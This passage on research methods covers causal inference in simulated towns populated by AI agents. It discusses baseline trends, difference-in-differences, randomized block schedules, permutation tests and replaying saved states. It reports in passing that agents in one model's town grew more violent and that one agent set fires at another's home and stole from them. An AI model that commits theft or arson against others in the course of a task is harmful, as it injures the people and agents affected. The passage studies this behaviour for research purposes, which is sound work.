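A researcher who has only one population can measure it before and after a change, but the population may have been changing anyway. Gemini's town, which had no police patrol, became more violent over time. The classifier's raw flags, which include attempts and mentions of crimes, averaged 37 a day over the first eight days and 80 a day over the last nine. A t-test on the daily totals gives a p-value of about 0.0025. If someone had introduced a patrol on the ninth day, it would have appeared to more than double the violations even if it had no effect.

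Ecologists often add an untreated site and subtract its change from the treated site's change over the same period. Daily flags rose by 29 in the mixed town, so subtracting that rise would attribute an increase of 14 a day to the imaginary patrol. They rose by 3 in Claude's town, which would give an increase of 40. The true effect is zero in both cases. The subtraction works only if the two populations would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. A long record from before the treatment can make that more believable, but towns with different models are poor controls for each other.

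Randomizing the timing is a better safeguard. The researcher with the common fund could divide 200 rounds into 20 blocks of ten rounds and randomly choose ten blocks to include the reminder. A permutation test can then compare the actual schedule with all 184,756 possible ones. Trends and correlations between rounds don't invalidate this test, because if the reminder has no effect on anybody, those trends and correlations would have been the same under any schedule.

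The estimated size of the effect is less reliable, because agents may remember the reminder after it disappears, which usually makes the two kinds of block look too similar. She can reduce this problem by excluding the first few rounds of each block, if she decides to do so beforehand. If a change can't be undone, such as telling the agents a secret, she can randomly choose the block in which to introduce it, but with 20 possible starting blocks the p-value can't fall below 1/20. With either design, the result applies to this population and its history.

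A researcher can use saved states to test an explanation she has traced in a log. For Kade's theft, she would restore the town to the moment before Flora set the second fire at Kade's home, then run 20 continuations in which the fire happens and 20 in which the software blocks it. Suppose Kade steals from Flora in 12 of the continuations with the fire and 1 of those without it. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0004, and she can conclude that the fire made the theft more likely in this town at that point. For this narrow claim, each continuation is an independent unit because she assigned them separately from the same saved state.

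To restore the tenth day of a run, a researcher needs a complete saved state and the same model version. She also has to switch off the live news and internet access or replay a recording of them. Akkil and colleagues say the live feeds on their platform can be turned off. A researcher who can restore the tenth day this way can also restore the first, and each continuation from the first day is a new run of the whole configuration.
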